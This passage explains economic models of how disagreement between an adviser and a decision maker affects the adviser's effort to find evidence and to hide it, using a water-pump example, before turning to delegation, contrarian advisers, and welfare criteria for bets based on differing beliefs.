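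In the simplest case, the evidence is public and Bob sees it as soon as Ann finds it. With *r* at 0.5, a signal is then worth 0.5 to Ann from uncertainty reduction plus 0.75 × *m*² from persuasion, the same as its effect on Bob's pump was worth to her in the shared project.

Suppose that finding a signal with probability *p* costs Ann *p*² ÷ (1 − *p*). The cost is small for a casual search and rises without limit as success becomes certain. She increases *p* until the marginal cost, 1 ÷ (1 − *p*)² − 1, equals the value of a signal. If that value is *V*, she chooses

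*p* = 1 − 1 ÷ √(1 + *V*)

| Ann's prior mean | Value of a signal to Ann | Probability that she finds one | Bob's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Under his own prior, Bob expects a loss of 1 without a signal and 0.5 with one. He benefits from the evidence even though he doesn't expect it to favour Ann. His loss doesn't include Ann's effort, which matters when judging the arrangement as a whole.

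When only Ann sees the signal, she has another reason to look for one. If she finds nothing, Bob moves from 0 to *a*, and her expected loss rises by (*m* − *a*)² − *m*², or *a*² − 2*am*. She can avoid this by finding a signal and showing it to him. For an adviser with a prior mean of 2, *a* is −0.24, and avoiding this prejudice lowers her expected loss by 1.01.

The three parts together give the value of a signal to an adviser who shows Bob everything she finds. Ann does slightly better because she can hide signals. The next table shows that benefit in a separate column, and the last two columns account for both Ann's hiding and Bob's suspicion.

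| Ann's prior mean | Uncertainty reduction | Persuasion | Avoiding prejudice | Option to hide | Total value | Probability that she finds a signal | Bob's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 1.47 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.01 | 0.02 | 4.53 | 0.57 | 0.82 |

Ann sees very little value in being able to hide signals because she expects them to support her. At a prior mean of 2, she thinks she will want to hide only 4 per cent of the signals she finds, while Bob thinks she will want to hide 37 per cent. His suspicion follows from his own prior, so she regards it as largely unjustified and works harder to overcome it.

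In this example, both would do better if Ann couldn't hide anything. If the surveyor reported to both of them, Ann would search a little less, but Bob's expected loss would fall from 0.82 to 0.74, and Ann's, counting her effort, would fall from 4.19 to 3.74. Ann would therefore agree in advance to make the result public, even though she might regret it afterwards.

This preference for openness does not hold in every model of biased advice. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* studies an adviser who can run one test after another and weighs the two kinds of error differently from the decision maker. If their preferences are far enough apart, the decision maker does at least as well when the adviser tests in private as when the adviser tests openly.

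### Whether to choose an adviser who disagrees

If Ann's effort is fixed, perhaps because she has already finished searching, Bob should choose an adviser who agrees with him. All advisers are then equally likely to have a signal, but only a like-minded one will always show it to him. If each adviser finds a signal with probability 0.5, Bob's expected loss rises from 0.75 when the adviser's prior mean is 0 to 0.80 when it is 1 and 0.85 when it is 2.

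If advisers choose their own effort, those who disagree more are more likely to find a signal. This is clear for public evidence, since the persuasion term grows with *m*². It is less obvious for private evidence, because a more distant adviser also hides more. Che and Kartik imagine replacing an adviser with a more distant one while Bob's expectation of effort stays the same. The new adviser could hide exactly the signals the old one hid and still gain more from finding a signal, because she expects it to be more favourable and has more to lose from silence. Choosing for herself which signals to hide can only increase that gain. She therefore works harder than Bob expects, and he has to revise his expectation upwards until it matches her effort.

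This last step is complicated because how hard Bob expects Ann to search affects how hard she searches. If he thinks she searched hard, he takes her silence as worse news, which gives her more reason to search hard. For some costs of effort, his expectation may be correct at more than one level of effort. Che and Kartik compared advisers at the highest such level. The complication disappears if the evidence is public or the disagreement is small.

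Bob has to weigh the adviser's extra effort against the signals the adviser hides. Che and Kartik proved that the extra effort always matters more if the disagreement is small enough. When *m* is close to 0, the size of each effect depends on a different power of *m*.

- The persuasion term is proportional to *m*², so the rise in Ann's effort and Bob's benefit from it are also roughly proportional to *m*².
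- The interval of hidden signals has a length proportional to *m*, so the chance that a signal falls inside it is too. The error that Bob makes when Ann hides such a signal is also proportional to *m*, and he loses the square of that error. His expected loss from hidden signals is therefore roughly proportional to *m*³.

When *m* is small, *m*³ is much smaller than *m*². With *m* at 0.1, or one metre of disagreement, the extra effort reduces Bob's expected loss by about 0.001, while the hidden signals increase it by only about 0.00003. Doubling the disagreement multiplies the benefit by about four and the harm by about eight, so the harm equals the benefit only when the disagreement is much larger. Bob's suspicion also matters little when the disagreement is small. At one metre, avoiding prejudice adds less than 2 per cent to the persuasion motive.

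The proof shows that some disagreement is better than none, but not that the benefit is large. It also depends on the assumption that Ann always works a little harder when her incentive is stronger. If she were already searching as hard as she could, her effort would be fixed, and Bob should choose a like-minded adviser.

### How far apart they should be

In the basic model with public evidence, Bob would choose the most extreme adviser he could find, because every increase in their disagreement, *m*, makes her work harder and she cannot hide the result. With private evidence and the costs used here, his expected loss is also still falling at *m* = 3, where it is 0.77. It is hard to believe that Bob should choose such an extreme adviser, and Che and Kartik considered several changes to the model that bear on this conclusion.

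Ann's effort might determine how precise her signal is rather than whether she finds one. If Bob can see how precise it is, he gives a more precise signal more weight, so Ann expects it to persuade him more. An adviser who disagrees therefore still works harder. With public evidence, raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth 0.1 to a like-minded adviser and 0.46 to one with a prior mean of 2. Raising it from 0.9 to 1 is worth 0.1 to the first and 0.14 to the second. As in the shared project, disagreement matters most while the evidence is weak. This version of the model sets no limit on how far apart Ann and Bob should be.

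**Evidence that the adviser can distort.** Ann might also be able to shift a result by selecting data or choosing a convenient method. Che and Kartik assumed that larger shifts are harder to make and that precise evidence is harder to distort. An adviser who disagrees more will distort more, so Bob will give her reports less weight. He will discount precise reports less, so Ann still has a reason to work to produce them. Che and Kartik argued this informally and did not derive a best distance between the two priors. The argument requires distortion to be difficult, because if Ann could easily invent any result, finding a real one would not help her convince Bob.

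**Confirmation bias** might lead Bob to dismiss results that are far from what he expects. Che and Kartik followed Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag's 1999 model of this bias, in which a person sometimes unknowingly misreads evidence against his view as support for it. They assumed Ann knows about Bob's bias. The further her prior is from his, the more likely she thinks it is that the evidence will be far from his prior and that he will ignore it.

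For example, suppose the evidence is public and Bob dismisses a signal *s* with probability 1 − e^(−0.1*s*²). He then dismisses a signal of 1 about 10 per cent of the time, a signal of 2 a third of the time and a signal of 4 about 80 per cent of the time.

| Ann's prior mean | Her probability of finding a signal if Bob is unbiased | Her probability if Bob is biased |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
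| 2 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.32 |

Ann works hardest for a biased Bob when her prior mean is about 3.6. Beyond that point she increasingly expects him to ignore whatever she finds, so she works less. Bob should therefore avoid extreme advisers, but Che and Kartik found that he should still choose someone who disagrees with him somewhat, at least if his bias is not too strong.

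A person with no bias can behave in much the same way if he isn't sure that his adviser is competent. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Ann's readings have nothing to do with the depth and are scattered around his own guess with a variance of 25. A signal of 3 moves him to 1.2, but a signal of 4 moves him only to 0.89, and a signal of 5 only to 0.23, because by then he thinks Ann has probably made a mistake. An adviser who expects the evidence to be far from Bob's prior also expects it to damage her reputation, so she has less reason to look for it.

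This limits how far apart the views of the adviser and the decision maker should be, and it predicts that people will choose advisers closer to their own views in fields where it is hard to tell who is competent. Che and Kartik also suggested that leaders who are more confident in their own priors will more readily blame surprising findings on the adviser, which could explain why some leaders welcome dissent and others do not.

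**Paying the adviser.** So far Ann has had no choice about advising Bob. If she can refuse, he may have to pay her a fixed wage, and an adviser who works harder may need a higher one. Che and Kartik proved, for public or perfect signals, that Bob should still choose someone who disagrees with him if he cares more about the decision, relative to money, than advisers do. The same is true if an adviser who refuses expects him to replace her with someone closer to his own view.

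The second condition can make a dissenter cheaper to hire. With public evidence and the costs used above, a like-minded adviser needs a wage of 0.04 to cover her effort, because she knows an identical replacement would do the job as well. Suppose Ann's prior mean is 1 and Bob would replace her with a like-minded adviser. Her effort costs her 0.17, but she thinks her more thorough search improves Bob's decision by 0.19, so she would work without a wage.

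If her replacement would share her opinion, she gains nothing by doing the work herself, so Bob has to pay for all of her effort. This wage limits how much disagreement he should want. If Bob values good decisions λ times as highly as advisers do, relative to money, he should choose an adviser whose prior mean is √(2(λ − 1) ÷ 3). This is 0 when λ is 1, 0.82 when λ is 2 and 2.45 when λ is 10.

Confirmation bias, wages and doubts about competence can therefore each make an extreme adviser a poor choice, while variable precision and costly distortion leave the case for disagreement largely unchanged. That case is also limited for all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to drill, because wide disagreement can, as before, remove the adviser's motive to persuade. Che and Kartik contrast their model with one by Robert Dur and Otto Swank (2005), who studied a choice between two options. In that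 model, moderate advisers value information most, and a decision maker who leans toward neither option should choose an adviser like himself.

Bob might try to counter hidden signals by consulting a second adviser with the opposite view. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, found that this can weaken the experts' incentive to search. Their experts can conceal what they find, and each wants to push the decision maker's belief as far as possible in one direction. When one expert gathers more information, the others gather less. A decision maker may therefore prefer a single biased expert even if others with the opposite bias are available.

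### Scientists, judges and devil's advocates

Che and Kartik applied the model to Galileo, who wanted to persuade people that the earth moves. Critics objected that a stone dropped from a height should then land far from the point directly below. Galileo answered that someone shut inside a smoothly sailing ship cannot tell whether it is moving. A scientist who already believed that the earth moves had more to gain from finding this argument than one who shared the common opinion. The public had reason to be sceptical of such a scientist until he produced his argument, since he might have been hiding evidence against his view. The example illustrates both effects but is weak evidence for them, because people remember the dissenters who turned out to be right.

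Che and Kartik also looked at the US Supreme Court, whose judges write opinions partly to convince lower courts and the public. If judges who disagree try harder to persuade, divided cases should produce more thorough opinions. In a simple regression, they found that majority opinions tend to be longer when more judges dissent. This fits the theory, but cases that divide the court are probably harder, and a majority may need extra pages to answer the dissent.

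The same reasoning could explain why people play devil's advocate. Someone who agrees with Ann can pretend to disagree so that she looks for better arguments. This works only while she is unsure of that person's real opinion, because she has no reason to persuade someone she knows already agrees with her.

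## Differences of opinion, differences of preference, and who should decide

So far, Ann and Bob have wanted the same pump whenever they agreed on the depth of the water. Many advisers would want a different pump from Bob even if they agreed with him about the depth. A surveyor who also sells pumps may want Bob to buy a more powerful one whatever the depth, and a tenant who pays for the electricity may want a weaker one. Bob may be unable to tell the pump seller from someone who sincerely believes that the water is deeper than Bob thinks. Che and Kartik added such preferences to their model and found that an adviser with different preferences and one with different opinions can hide evidence in the same way but still differ in how hard they work to find it.

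### Why a preference alone gives no reason to persuade

Let *b* be Ann's *preference bias*. She wants a pump suited to a depth *b* units greater than the true one, and her loss is the square of the distance between that pump and Bob's choice. As before, her prior mean is *m*, Bob's is 0, and one unit is ten metres. After both see a signal, their opinions still differ by (1 − *r*) × *m*, so the pump Ann wants differs from the one Bob chooses by (1 − *r*) × *m* + *b*. For any given effort that Bob expects from Ann, only this sum determines which signals she hides. With *r* at 0.5, the sum is 1 both for an adviser who initially thinks the water is 20 metres deeper than Bob does (*m* = 2, *b* = 0) and for one who shares his opinion but wants a pump for 10 metres more than the true depth (*m* = 0, *b* = 1). If Bob expects equal effort from these two advisers, they hide the same signals, and he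 draws the same conclusion from their silence.

The two advisers have different reasons to search. Suppose the evidence is public. The first adviser expects a signal to bring Bob closer to her view. The second shares Bob's prior, so she expects a signal to leave his best guess unchanged on average. She thinks his choice will fall short of what she wants by 1 with or without the evidence. A signal is therefore worth only 0.5 to her, all of it from reducing uncertainty, and it would be worth the same if *b* were 0 or 10.

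A preference does matter when it is combined with a different opinion. In general,

value of a public signal = *r* × prior variance + (2*r* − *r*²) × *m*² + 2*rbm*

The first two terms are uncertainty reduction and persuasion, as before. Che and Kartik call the third *reinforcement*, which is positive if Ann's preference and opinion point the same way and negative if they point in opposite directions. When *r* is 0.5 and *m* is 1, the formula becomes 0.5 + 0.75 + *b*. In the next table, the gap is what Ann wants minus what Bob chooses, averaged over the results she expects.

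| Ann's preference bias | Gap without a signal | Gap with a signal | Value of a signal to Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| −1.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| −2 | −1 | −1.5 | −0.75 |

A signal always narrows the gap in their opinions by 0.5. With quadratic losses, this benefits Ann more when the total gap is large, so a positive *b* helps.

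When *b* is −1.25, Ann has no incentive to learn. She thinks the water is 10 metres deeper than Bob does, but she wants a pump for 12.5 metres less than the true depth. If nobody finds a signal, Bob's pump is only 2.5 metres deeper than she wants. She expects a signal to persuade him to go 5 metres deeper, which raises her loss by 0.75² − 0.25² = 0.5. This cancels the 0.5 she gains from reducing uncertainty. If *b* were any lower, she would pay to prevent the test.

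When only Ann sees the signal, a preference alone does give her some reason to search, because Bob will suspect her of hiding a signal if she reports nothing. With the costs of effort used earlier, an adviser with *b* = 1 and no difference of opinion finds a signal with probability 0.29, compared with 0.18 for a like-minded adviser. But she also hides signals, and Bob's expected loss is slightly higher with her (0.92) than with the like-minded adviser (0.91). His expected loss is 0.82 with the adviser whose prior mean is 2, even though the decision she prefers after a signal is as far from his as it is for the adviser with *b* = 1.

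Unlike a small difference of opinion, a small difference of preference does not always help Bob. Che and Kartik explain that when the preference bias is small, the adviser's extra effort and hidden signals have effects of the same order of magnitude, so neither is sure to outweigh the other. In their numerical example, Bob does worse as the bias grows from zero, and a biased adviser serves him better than a like-minded one only when the bias is above about 1.4.

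### Zealots, sceptics and advisers whose biases cancel

Che and Kartik call an adviser a *zealot* if she believes the evidence will move the decision in the direction she prefers, and a *sceptic* if she doubts that it will. Suppose two pump sellers each have a preference bias of 1, but one thinks the water is 10 metres deeper than Bob does and the other thinks it is 10 metres shallower. A public signal is worth 2.25 to the first seller, the zealot, and 0.25 to the second, the sceptic, so the zealot finds one with probability 0.45 and the sceptic with probability 0.11. The zealot also searches harder than the sceptic when the evidence is private, provided the sceptic would still want a deeper pump than Bob after seeing a signal.

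Bob would get more honest advice from the sceptic, but much less evidence. Her doubts partly offset her interest in selling a large pump, so she differs from him less after a signal and hides fewer signals.

If Bob can choose advisers by both opinion and preference, he can find one who hides nothing but still wants to persuade him. Her preference bias must be −(1 − *r*) × *m*. If *r* is 0.5, she could be a tenant who thinks the water is 20 metres deeper than Bob does but wants a pump for 10 metres less than the true depth. Once they have both seen a signal, they want the same pump, so she has no reason to hide the signal. Without a signal, she wants a pump for 10 metres more than Bob would choose, so she gains *r*² × *m*² from persuading him, on top of the usual gain from reducing uncertainty.

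The last column of this table shows how Bob would do with an adviser who has the same opinion but no preference bias, when the evidence is private.

| Ann's prior mean | Offsetting preference bias | Probability that she finds a signal | Bob's expected loss | His loss without the offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
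| 3 | −1.5 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The offset makes Ann honest but less eager to gather information. In this example, its net effect is slightly harmful when the difference of opinion is small and slightly helpful when it is large. Che and Kartik note that if Bob could find advisers with any combination of traits, he could keep reducing his loss by increasing *m* and adjusting *b* to match. In practice, there are probably few people who expect deep water and want a shallow pump in exactly the right proportions.

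### Who should decide

Instead of asking Ann for advice, Bob could let her order the pump. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole argued that delegation raises an agent's initiative, because she has more reason to learn what to do if nobody can overrule her. The drawback is that the principal, the person who delegated the decision, loses control over the choice.

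Che and Kartik replied that an agent who can act on her prior has nobody to convince. Suppose Ann's prior mean is 1, she has no preference bias, and the evidence is public.

| | Ann's expected loss without a signal | Ann's expected loss with a signal | Value of a signal to Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob decides | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Ann decides | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Delegation improves Ann's position in both columns. When there is a signal, she gains 0.25 because she can interpret it in her own way, which is the effect Aghion and Tirole described. When there is no signal, she gains 1 because she can order the pump she thinks best instead of accepting Bob's choice. Che and Kartik call this second effect *complacency*. It is larger than the first by 0.75, which equals the persuasion term she loses. If Ann alone searches, the probability that she finds a signal falls from 0.33 to 0.18.

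The two models differ in what happens when nobody learns anything. Aghion and Tirole assumed that the principal and the agent would then both prefer to do nothing, so it doesn't matter which of them has the authority. If that were true of Ann and Bob, the complacency effect would vanish, and delegation would raise a signal's value to Ann by 0.25. The assumption suits an investor who never backs a company she knows nothing about, but not Bob, who has to order some pump, or a central bank that has to set an interest rate every month.

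Both people can search in this version of Che and Kartik's model, so delegation also changes Bob's incentives, because he is the one who wants to persuade when Ann decides. If they face the same costs of effort, Ann finds a signal with probability 0.31 and Bob with probability 0.14 when Bob has authority, and delegation swaps these numbers. The chance that at least one of them finds a signal is 40 per cent either way, but under delegation Bob does most of the searching and still has to accept Ann's interpretation of the result. Che and Kartik proved that with public evidence Bob should keep the authority however far apart their opinions are.

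If Ann differs from Bob only in preference, the two effects of delegation cancel. Ordering the pump herself reduces her loss by *b*² whether or not she has a signal, so her incentive to search doesn't change. Bob still prefers to decide, because by delegating he would lose control without gaining any extra evidence.

It is harder to say whether Bob should delegate when Ann's evidence is private. Delegating then has a further drawback, because Ann no longer has a reason to avoid Bob's suspicion. But Bob doesn't have full control even if he keeps the decision, since Ann can influence him by hiding signals. Che and Kartik could not say which arrangement is better for every adviser Bob might be given, but they could say what he should do if he also chooses the adviser. He should choose someone who disagrees with him slightly and keep the decision for himself. If he were going to delegate, he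 should pick someone like-minded, but with a like-minded adviser it makes no difference who decides, and he does better with advice from someone who disagrees slightly.

In earlier work, by contrast, Wouter Dessein (2002) found that a decision maker should delegate to an expert who already knows the state but cannot prove it, whenever their conflict is small. Delegation then prevents the expert's knowledge from being lost in vague or misleading talk, and it cannot discourage the expert from gathering information, because the expert already has it. The case for delegation is weaker when the expert has to acquire information at a cost. Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani (2016), in *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission*, found that asking a biased expert for advice may often work better than letting the expert decide. Decisions based on such advice can even be more precise than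 those of a decision maker who gathers the information personally at the same cost.

### When there are only two options

Bob could order a pump for any depth, so evidence could move his choice up or down by any amount. But many decisions offer only two options, and this changes which advisers work hardest.

Suppose Bob must decide whether to drill a field. Drilling gains 1 or loses 1 with equal probability, and everyone agrees on this. Ann gets an extra *b* if Bob drills, whatever the outcome, so she and Bob differ only in preference. A perfect public test is available. Bob leans very slightly towards drilling, so he will drill unless the test shows that drilling would lose.

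Without the test, Ann expects a payoff of *b*. With it, Bob drills only if the well is good, so she expects 0.5 × (1 + *b*). The test is worth 0.5 × (1 − *b*) to her, which increases without limit as she becomes more opposed to drilling. If Ann made the decision herself, the test would be worth most to her when she had no preference for or against drilling.

| Ann's extra payoff from drilling | Value of the test if Bob decides | Value of the test if Ann decides |
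|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The middle column illustrates a result from Gerardi and Yariv's *Costly Expertise*, which studies how a principal facing a binary decision should choose a committee of experts. As Che and Kartik describe the result, when information is public, the best expert is typically one with an extreme bias against what the principal would otherwise do. This expert already expects the outcome she likes least. New evidence may change the decision in her favour, and if it doesn't, she is no worse off.

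An adviser's incentive to search depends on the kind of decision Bob faces. When Bob chooses a depth, as in the pump example, an adviser who differs from him only in preference expects good and bad surprises to balance, and so has no incentive to search. If Bob is instead choosing between two options and already favours one, evidence can only move him towards the other, so the same difference in preference gives the adviser a strong incentive to search.

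The right-hand column shows why moderates can be the most diligent. If Ann can get the option she likes without investigating, a strong preference gives her little reason to investigate. In the example, an adviser with a bias of 0.8 who made the decision would value the test at 0.1, while one with a bias of 0.4 would value it at 0.3. Moderate advisers also work hardest in Dur and Swank's *Producing and Manipulating Information* (2005). Dur and Swank found that only an adviser with the same preferences as the policy maker has no reason to manipulate what she finds, but they concluded that policy makers appoint advisers with less extreme preferences than their own.

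As in the debate about authority, the incentive to gather information depends largely on who gets their way if nobody investigates. A person has much more reason to learn if the decision would otherwise go against her.

*Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) finds that a moderate agent is also best when people differ in opinion and the principal delegates the decision. The agent can design any test and bears a cost proportional to how much he expects it to reduce his uncertainty. Suppose Bob thinks the probability of water is 0.7 and lets an agent decide whether to drill. Bob gets 1 if the decision is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose also that, at the given cost of information, an agent with an even prior would choose a test with accuracy 0.8.

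| Agent's prior on water | Chance he is right if there is water | Chance he is right if there is none | Bob's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

An agent who shares Bob's prior concentrates on the state they both expect and neglects the other. An agent with an even prior learns more, but Bob thinks this agent pays too much attention to the possibility that the field is dry. The agent with a prior of 0.3 is worse than no agent, since Bob could get 0.7 by simply drilling. Ilinov and colleagues proved that the best agent's odds are the square root of the principal's. Bob's odds are 7 to 3, so his best agent has a prior of about 0.60, whatever information costs.

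In this setting, Bob could get the same behaviour from an agent who shares his prior but has a suitable preference for leaving the field alone. This works because the agent makes the decision and does not need to predict how anyone else will respond to the evidence. The equivalence between beliefs and preferences holds for payoffs of 1 and 0 but fails for some others. It also makes no difference whether the best agent decides or only recommends. If he recommends leaving the field alone, Bob's probability that it is dry rises from 0.3 to 0.72, so Bob follows the advice.

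Ilinov and colleagues also questioned whether Che and Kartik's result would hold if advisers could design their own tests. They thought it likely that an adviser who disagrees would then gather different evidence rather than more of it. They did not prove this, but the point is fair, because in Che and Kartik's model Ann can only decide how hard to look for one kind of signal.

### When to choose a contrarian

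If Bob can't find the ideal adviser, he may have to choose between one who leans towards his initial plan and one who leans against it. Evans and Reiche (2022), in *When is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?*, call the first a *conformist* and the second a *contrarian*. Both terms refer to preferences, not beliefs.

They found that a contrarian is better in two common situations. If experts can acquire only coarse information, a contrarian acquires more of it on average. If the decision maker can verify the information, a contrarian has less incentive to hide unfavourable evidence. In the drilling example, an adviser who dislikes drilling will gladly reveal that the well is bad. She may hide that it is good, but this does no harm, because Bob was going to drill anyway. An adviser who is keen enough on drilling will hide that the well is bad, which would have changed Bob's mind.

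The answer is less clear when the expert already knows everything or can learn fine details easily. In those cases, if the decision maker's prior over the state is symmetric, a conformist is better when the prior has a single peak, like a bell curve, so that middling states are the most likely, and a contrarian is better when it has two peaks, so that the truth probably lies well to one side or the other.

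### Consulting several advisers in turn

All these advisers care about the decision itself. Consultants may care mainly about getting the contract, and disagreement can then make them less honest. *Sequential Solicitation of Costly Information* (Shen, 2025) studies a client who visits several consultants and hires one, for a fixed fee, to carry out the action he recommended. Each consultant can pay for a signal about which of two actions is right. The client also has a private signal, which she may trust more than the consultants do.

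Suppose three consultants have signals that are right 60 per cent of the time, and their client thinks hers is right 70 per cent of the time. If they all report honestly, she should abandon her own view only when all three contradict it. She picks one at random from the consultants who recommended the action she takes.

A consultant who reports honestly will usually be on the winning side but may have to share that side with others. Shen calls this the *majority effect*. The opposing *minority effect* arises when the other two consultants have both contradicted the client. If the third also contradicts her, each has a one-third chance of the contract, but if he supports her, she follows her own view and he gets the contract for certain.

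When the consultants also think her signal is right 70 per cent of the time, each expects to win with probability 0.33 if he is honest and 0.30 if he reports the opposite of what he found. Each therefore does better by being honest, as long as information costs little enough. If they think her signal is right only 52 per cent of the time, they think the others are more likely to contradict her. The chance of winning by lying then rises to 0.336, slightly more than the chance of winning honestly. Shen proved that if they put the accuracy of her signal at 53.3 per cent or less, no procedure can guarantee both honest reports and the best use of them, however little information costs. With four or more consultants, a large disagreement also gives them an incentive to guess what the client already believes and recommend it.

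Shen found that when a client and her consultants agree about her signal, the client gives them the strongest incentive to investigate by visiting them one at a time, telling them nothing about earlier visits, and stopping once no further advice could change her mind. Each consultant then hopes that he is among the first and has few rivals. When the client and consultants disagree about her signal, this procedure cannot restore honesty if asking everyone at once would not.

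Inviting more consultants can solve this problem. If the group is large enough, the client needs the support of almost half of them before she acts on her own view. The minority is then nearly as large as the majority, and a consultant gains little by joining it. This remedy looks cheap in the model because the client pays nothing for visits and the consultants pay for their own research.

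## Whose beliefs should decide whether the inquiry was worth it

Ann works harder as Bob's adviser because she disagrees with him. By her prior, the extra work is well worth the effort, but by his it achieves much less. To say whether the two of them together are better off, we have to decide whose probabilities to use. Economists faced the same problem when they tried to judge bets.

### When everyone expects to gain

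Economists usually judge a change by the *Pareto criterion*, which counts it as an improvement if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers things as they were. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) compares two trades to show why the criterion is less convincing under uncertainty. In one, a person who prefers apples swaps her banana for an apple with someone who prefers bananas. In the other, two risk-neutral people each bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. One puts the probability at 2/3 and the other at 1/3, so each expects to turn a dollar into $1.33.

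The two trades are algebraically the same, and both satisfy the Pareto criterion. But a taste for apples cannot be mistaken, while at least one of the probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 must be wrong. Philippe Mongin called agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs *spurious unanimity*.

Some bets are certain to leave the bettors poorer as a group. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, retell a story about the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who disagreed about the stuffing of a pillow. Stiglitz put the probability of a natural filling at 0.9 and Wilson put it at 0.1. They bet $100. They could settle the bet only by cutting the pillow open, so they agreed that the winner would buy a new one for $50. Each expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35, but together they were sure to lose $50.

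### A verdict under every weighted average

Brunnermeier and colleagues imagine a planner who does not know whose belief is right. The planner treats a belief as reasonable if it is a weighted average of the parties' beliefs. If Ann puts the chance of water at 0.8 and Bob puts it at 0.2, every probability from 0.2 to 0.8 is reasonable. Where the parties agree on an overall statistic, such as an accident rate, reasonable beliefs must match it. The planner takes each reasonable belief in turn and uses it to calculate everyone's expected utility. This criterion has two versions.

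- If the planner has a rule for adding up people's utilities, one outcome is *belief-neutral superior* to another if its expected total is at least as high under every reasonable belief and higher under at least one.
- Without such a rule, an outcome is *belief-neutral inefficient* if, for every reasonable belief, there is a feasible alternative that makes somebody better off under that belief and nobody worse off. The alternative can differ from one belief to another. An outcome is *belief-neutral efficient* if there is no such alternative under any reasonable belief.

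The pillow bet fails both versions. If the planner adds up the two men's wealth, not betting is better whatever the planner believes, because the bet only moves $100 from one man to the other and ruins a $50 pillow. By Stiglitz's belief, the bet transfers an expected $80 from Wilson to him, so both would do better if Wilson handed over $80 and they left the pillow alone. By Wilson's belief, both would do better if Stiglitz handed Wilson the $80 instead.

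When people dislike risk, a bet can lower their total utility without destroying any wealth. In Ann and Bob's earlier bet on water, each expected to gain, but in either state one ends up with 1.6 and the other with 0.4. Their log wealth then adds up to ln 1.6 + ln 0.4 = −0.446, compared with 0 if they don't bet. Because the total falls by the same amount in both states, it falls under every belief.

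Many choices remain unranked. Suppose that Wilson had instead thought the pillow 90 per cent likely to contain poison, and that removing a poisonous pillow was worth $100 to the public. Cutting it open would then lose $35 on average under Stiglitz's belief and gain $85 under Wilson's. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene in such cases.

They also assume that the planner knows some beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence, and they set aside disagreements that come only from different priors. Applying their criterion to Ann and Bob therefore goes further than they did. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) studies which belief a planner should select when the planner fears that people's beliefs are misspecified.

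### One belief under which everyone would gain

Gilboa and colleagues made a smaller change to the Pareto criterion. A person is *involved* in a change unless he is indifferent between the old and new outcomes in every state. One allocation *no-betting Pareto dominates* another if it meets two conditions:

1. Everyone involved strictly prefers it by their own beliefs.
2. There is a single probability distribution under which everyone involved would strictly prefer it.

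The shared belief in the second condition can be one that nobody holds. In the oil bet, one person gains only if the probability of expensive oil is above 1/2 and the other only if it is below 1/2, so no shared belief makes both gain. Gilboa and colleagues proved that the same is true of every pure bet, meaning one in which people who are not risk-seeking each start with wealth that does not vary across states and only redistribute it. For all of them to gain under one belief, each would have to expect more money under that belief, which is impossible because the bet creates no money.

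Trades that share an existing risk can pass. In another of their examples, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 0.9 but won't risk her own money. Barry puts it at 0.3, but he is risk-neutral and will supply the $1 million for half the profit. Both would want this deal if they both held his belief or both held hers.

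The two proposals differ in how they treat a bet that fails their criteria. The pillow bet is worse than no bet under the belief-neutral criterion, but the no-betting criterion ranks neither above the other because both men prefer to bet. The no-betting criterion is easier to apply because a regulator does not need to know what anyone believes. The regulator could ask a pension fund and a bank to produce a single belief under which both gain from a proposed deal.

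Its weakness is that the shared belief can be anything. Two people might invest in a project because each is certain of a different state, and the project could pass only because it pays well in a third state that both think impossible. Gilboa and colleagues defend this by arguing that if one of the two must be wrong, both may be. But they concede that adding a far-fetched state in which a bet brings everyone eternal bliss would let the bet pass. The result therefore depends on which states the regulator agrees to consider.

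### The case for letting people act on their own beliefs

Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, raised the liberal objection. He saw no convincing reason for society to stop two investors from trading if they know that they want to trade only because their beliefs differ, and their trade harms nobody else. He also doubted that beliefs should be treated differently from tastes, since a person's choices alone cannot separate the two.

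Gilboa and colleagues, like Aumann, think people can sensibly argue about probabilities, and Ann pays for evidence to change Bob's mind about them. This is a good reason to treat beliefs and tastes differently, but it isn't by itself a reason to stop two adults from betting.

Brunnermeier and colleagues offer such a reason. Liberals accept limits on actions that harm other people. By Wilson's own belief, the bet gains him $35 and costs Stiglitz $85, so he is knowingly doing more harm than good. But Stiglitz knows Wilson's opinion and consents anyway. Even the three economists did not all agree that this counts as an externality in the usual economic sense, which is harm to a third party's interests.

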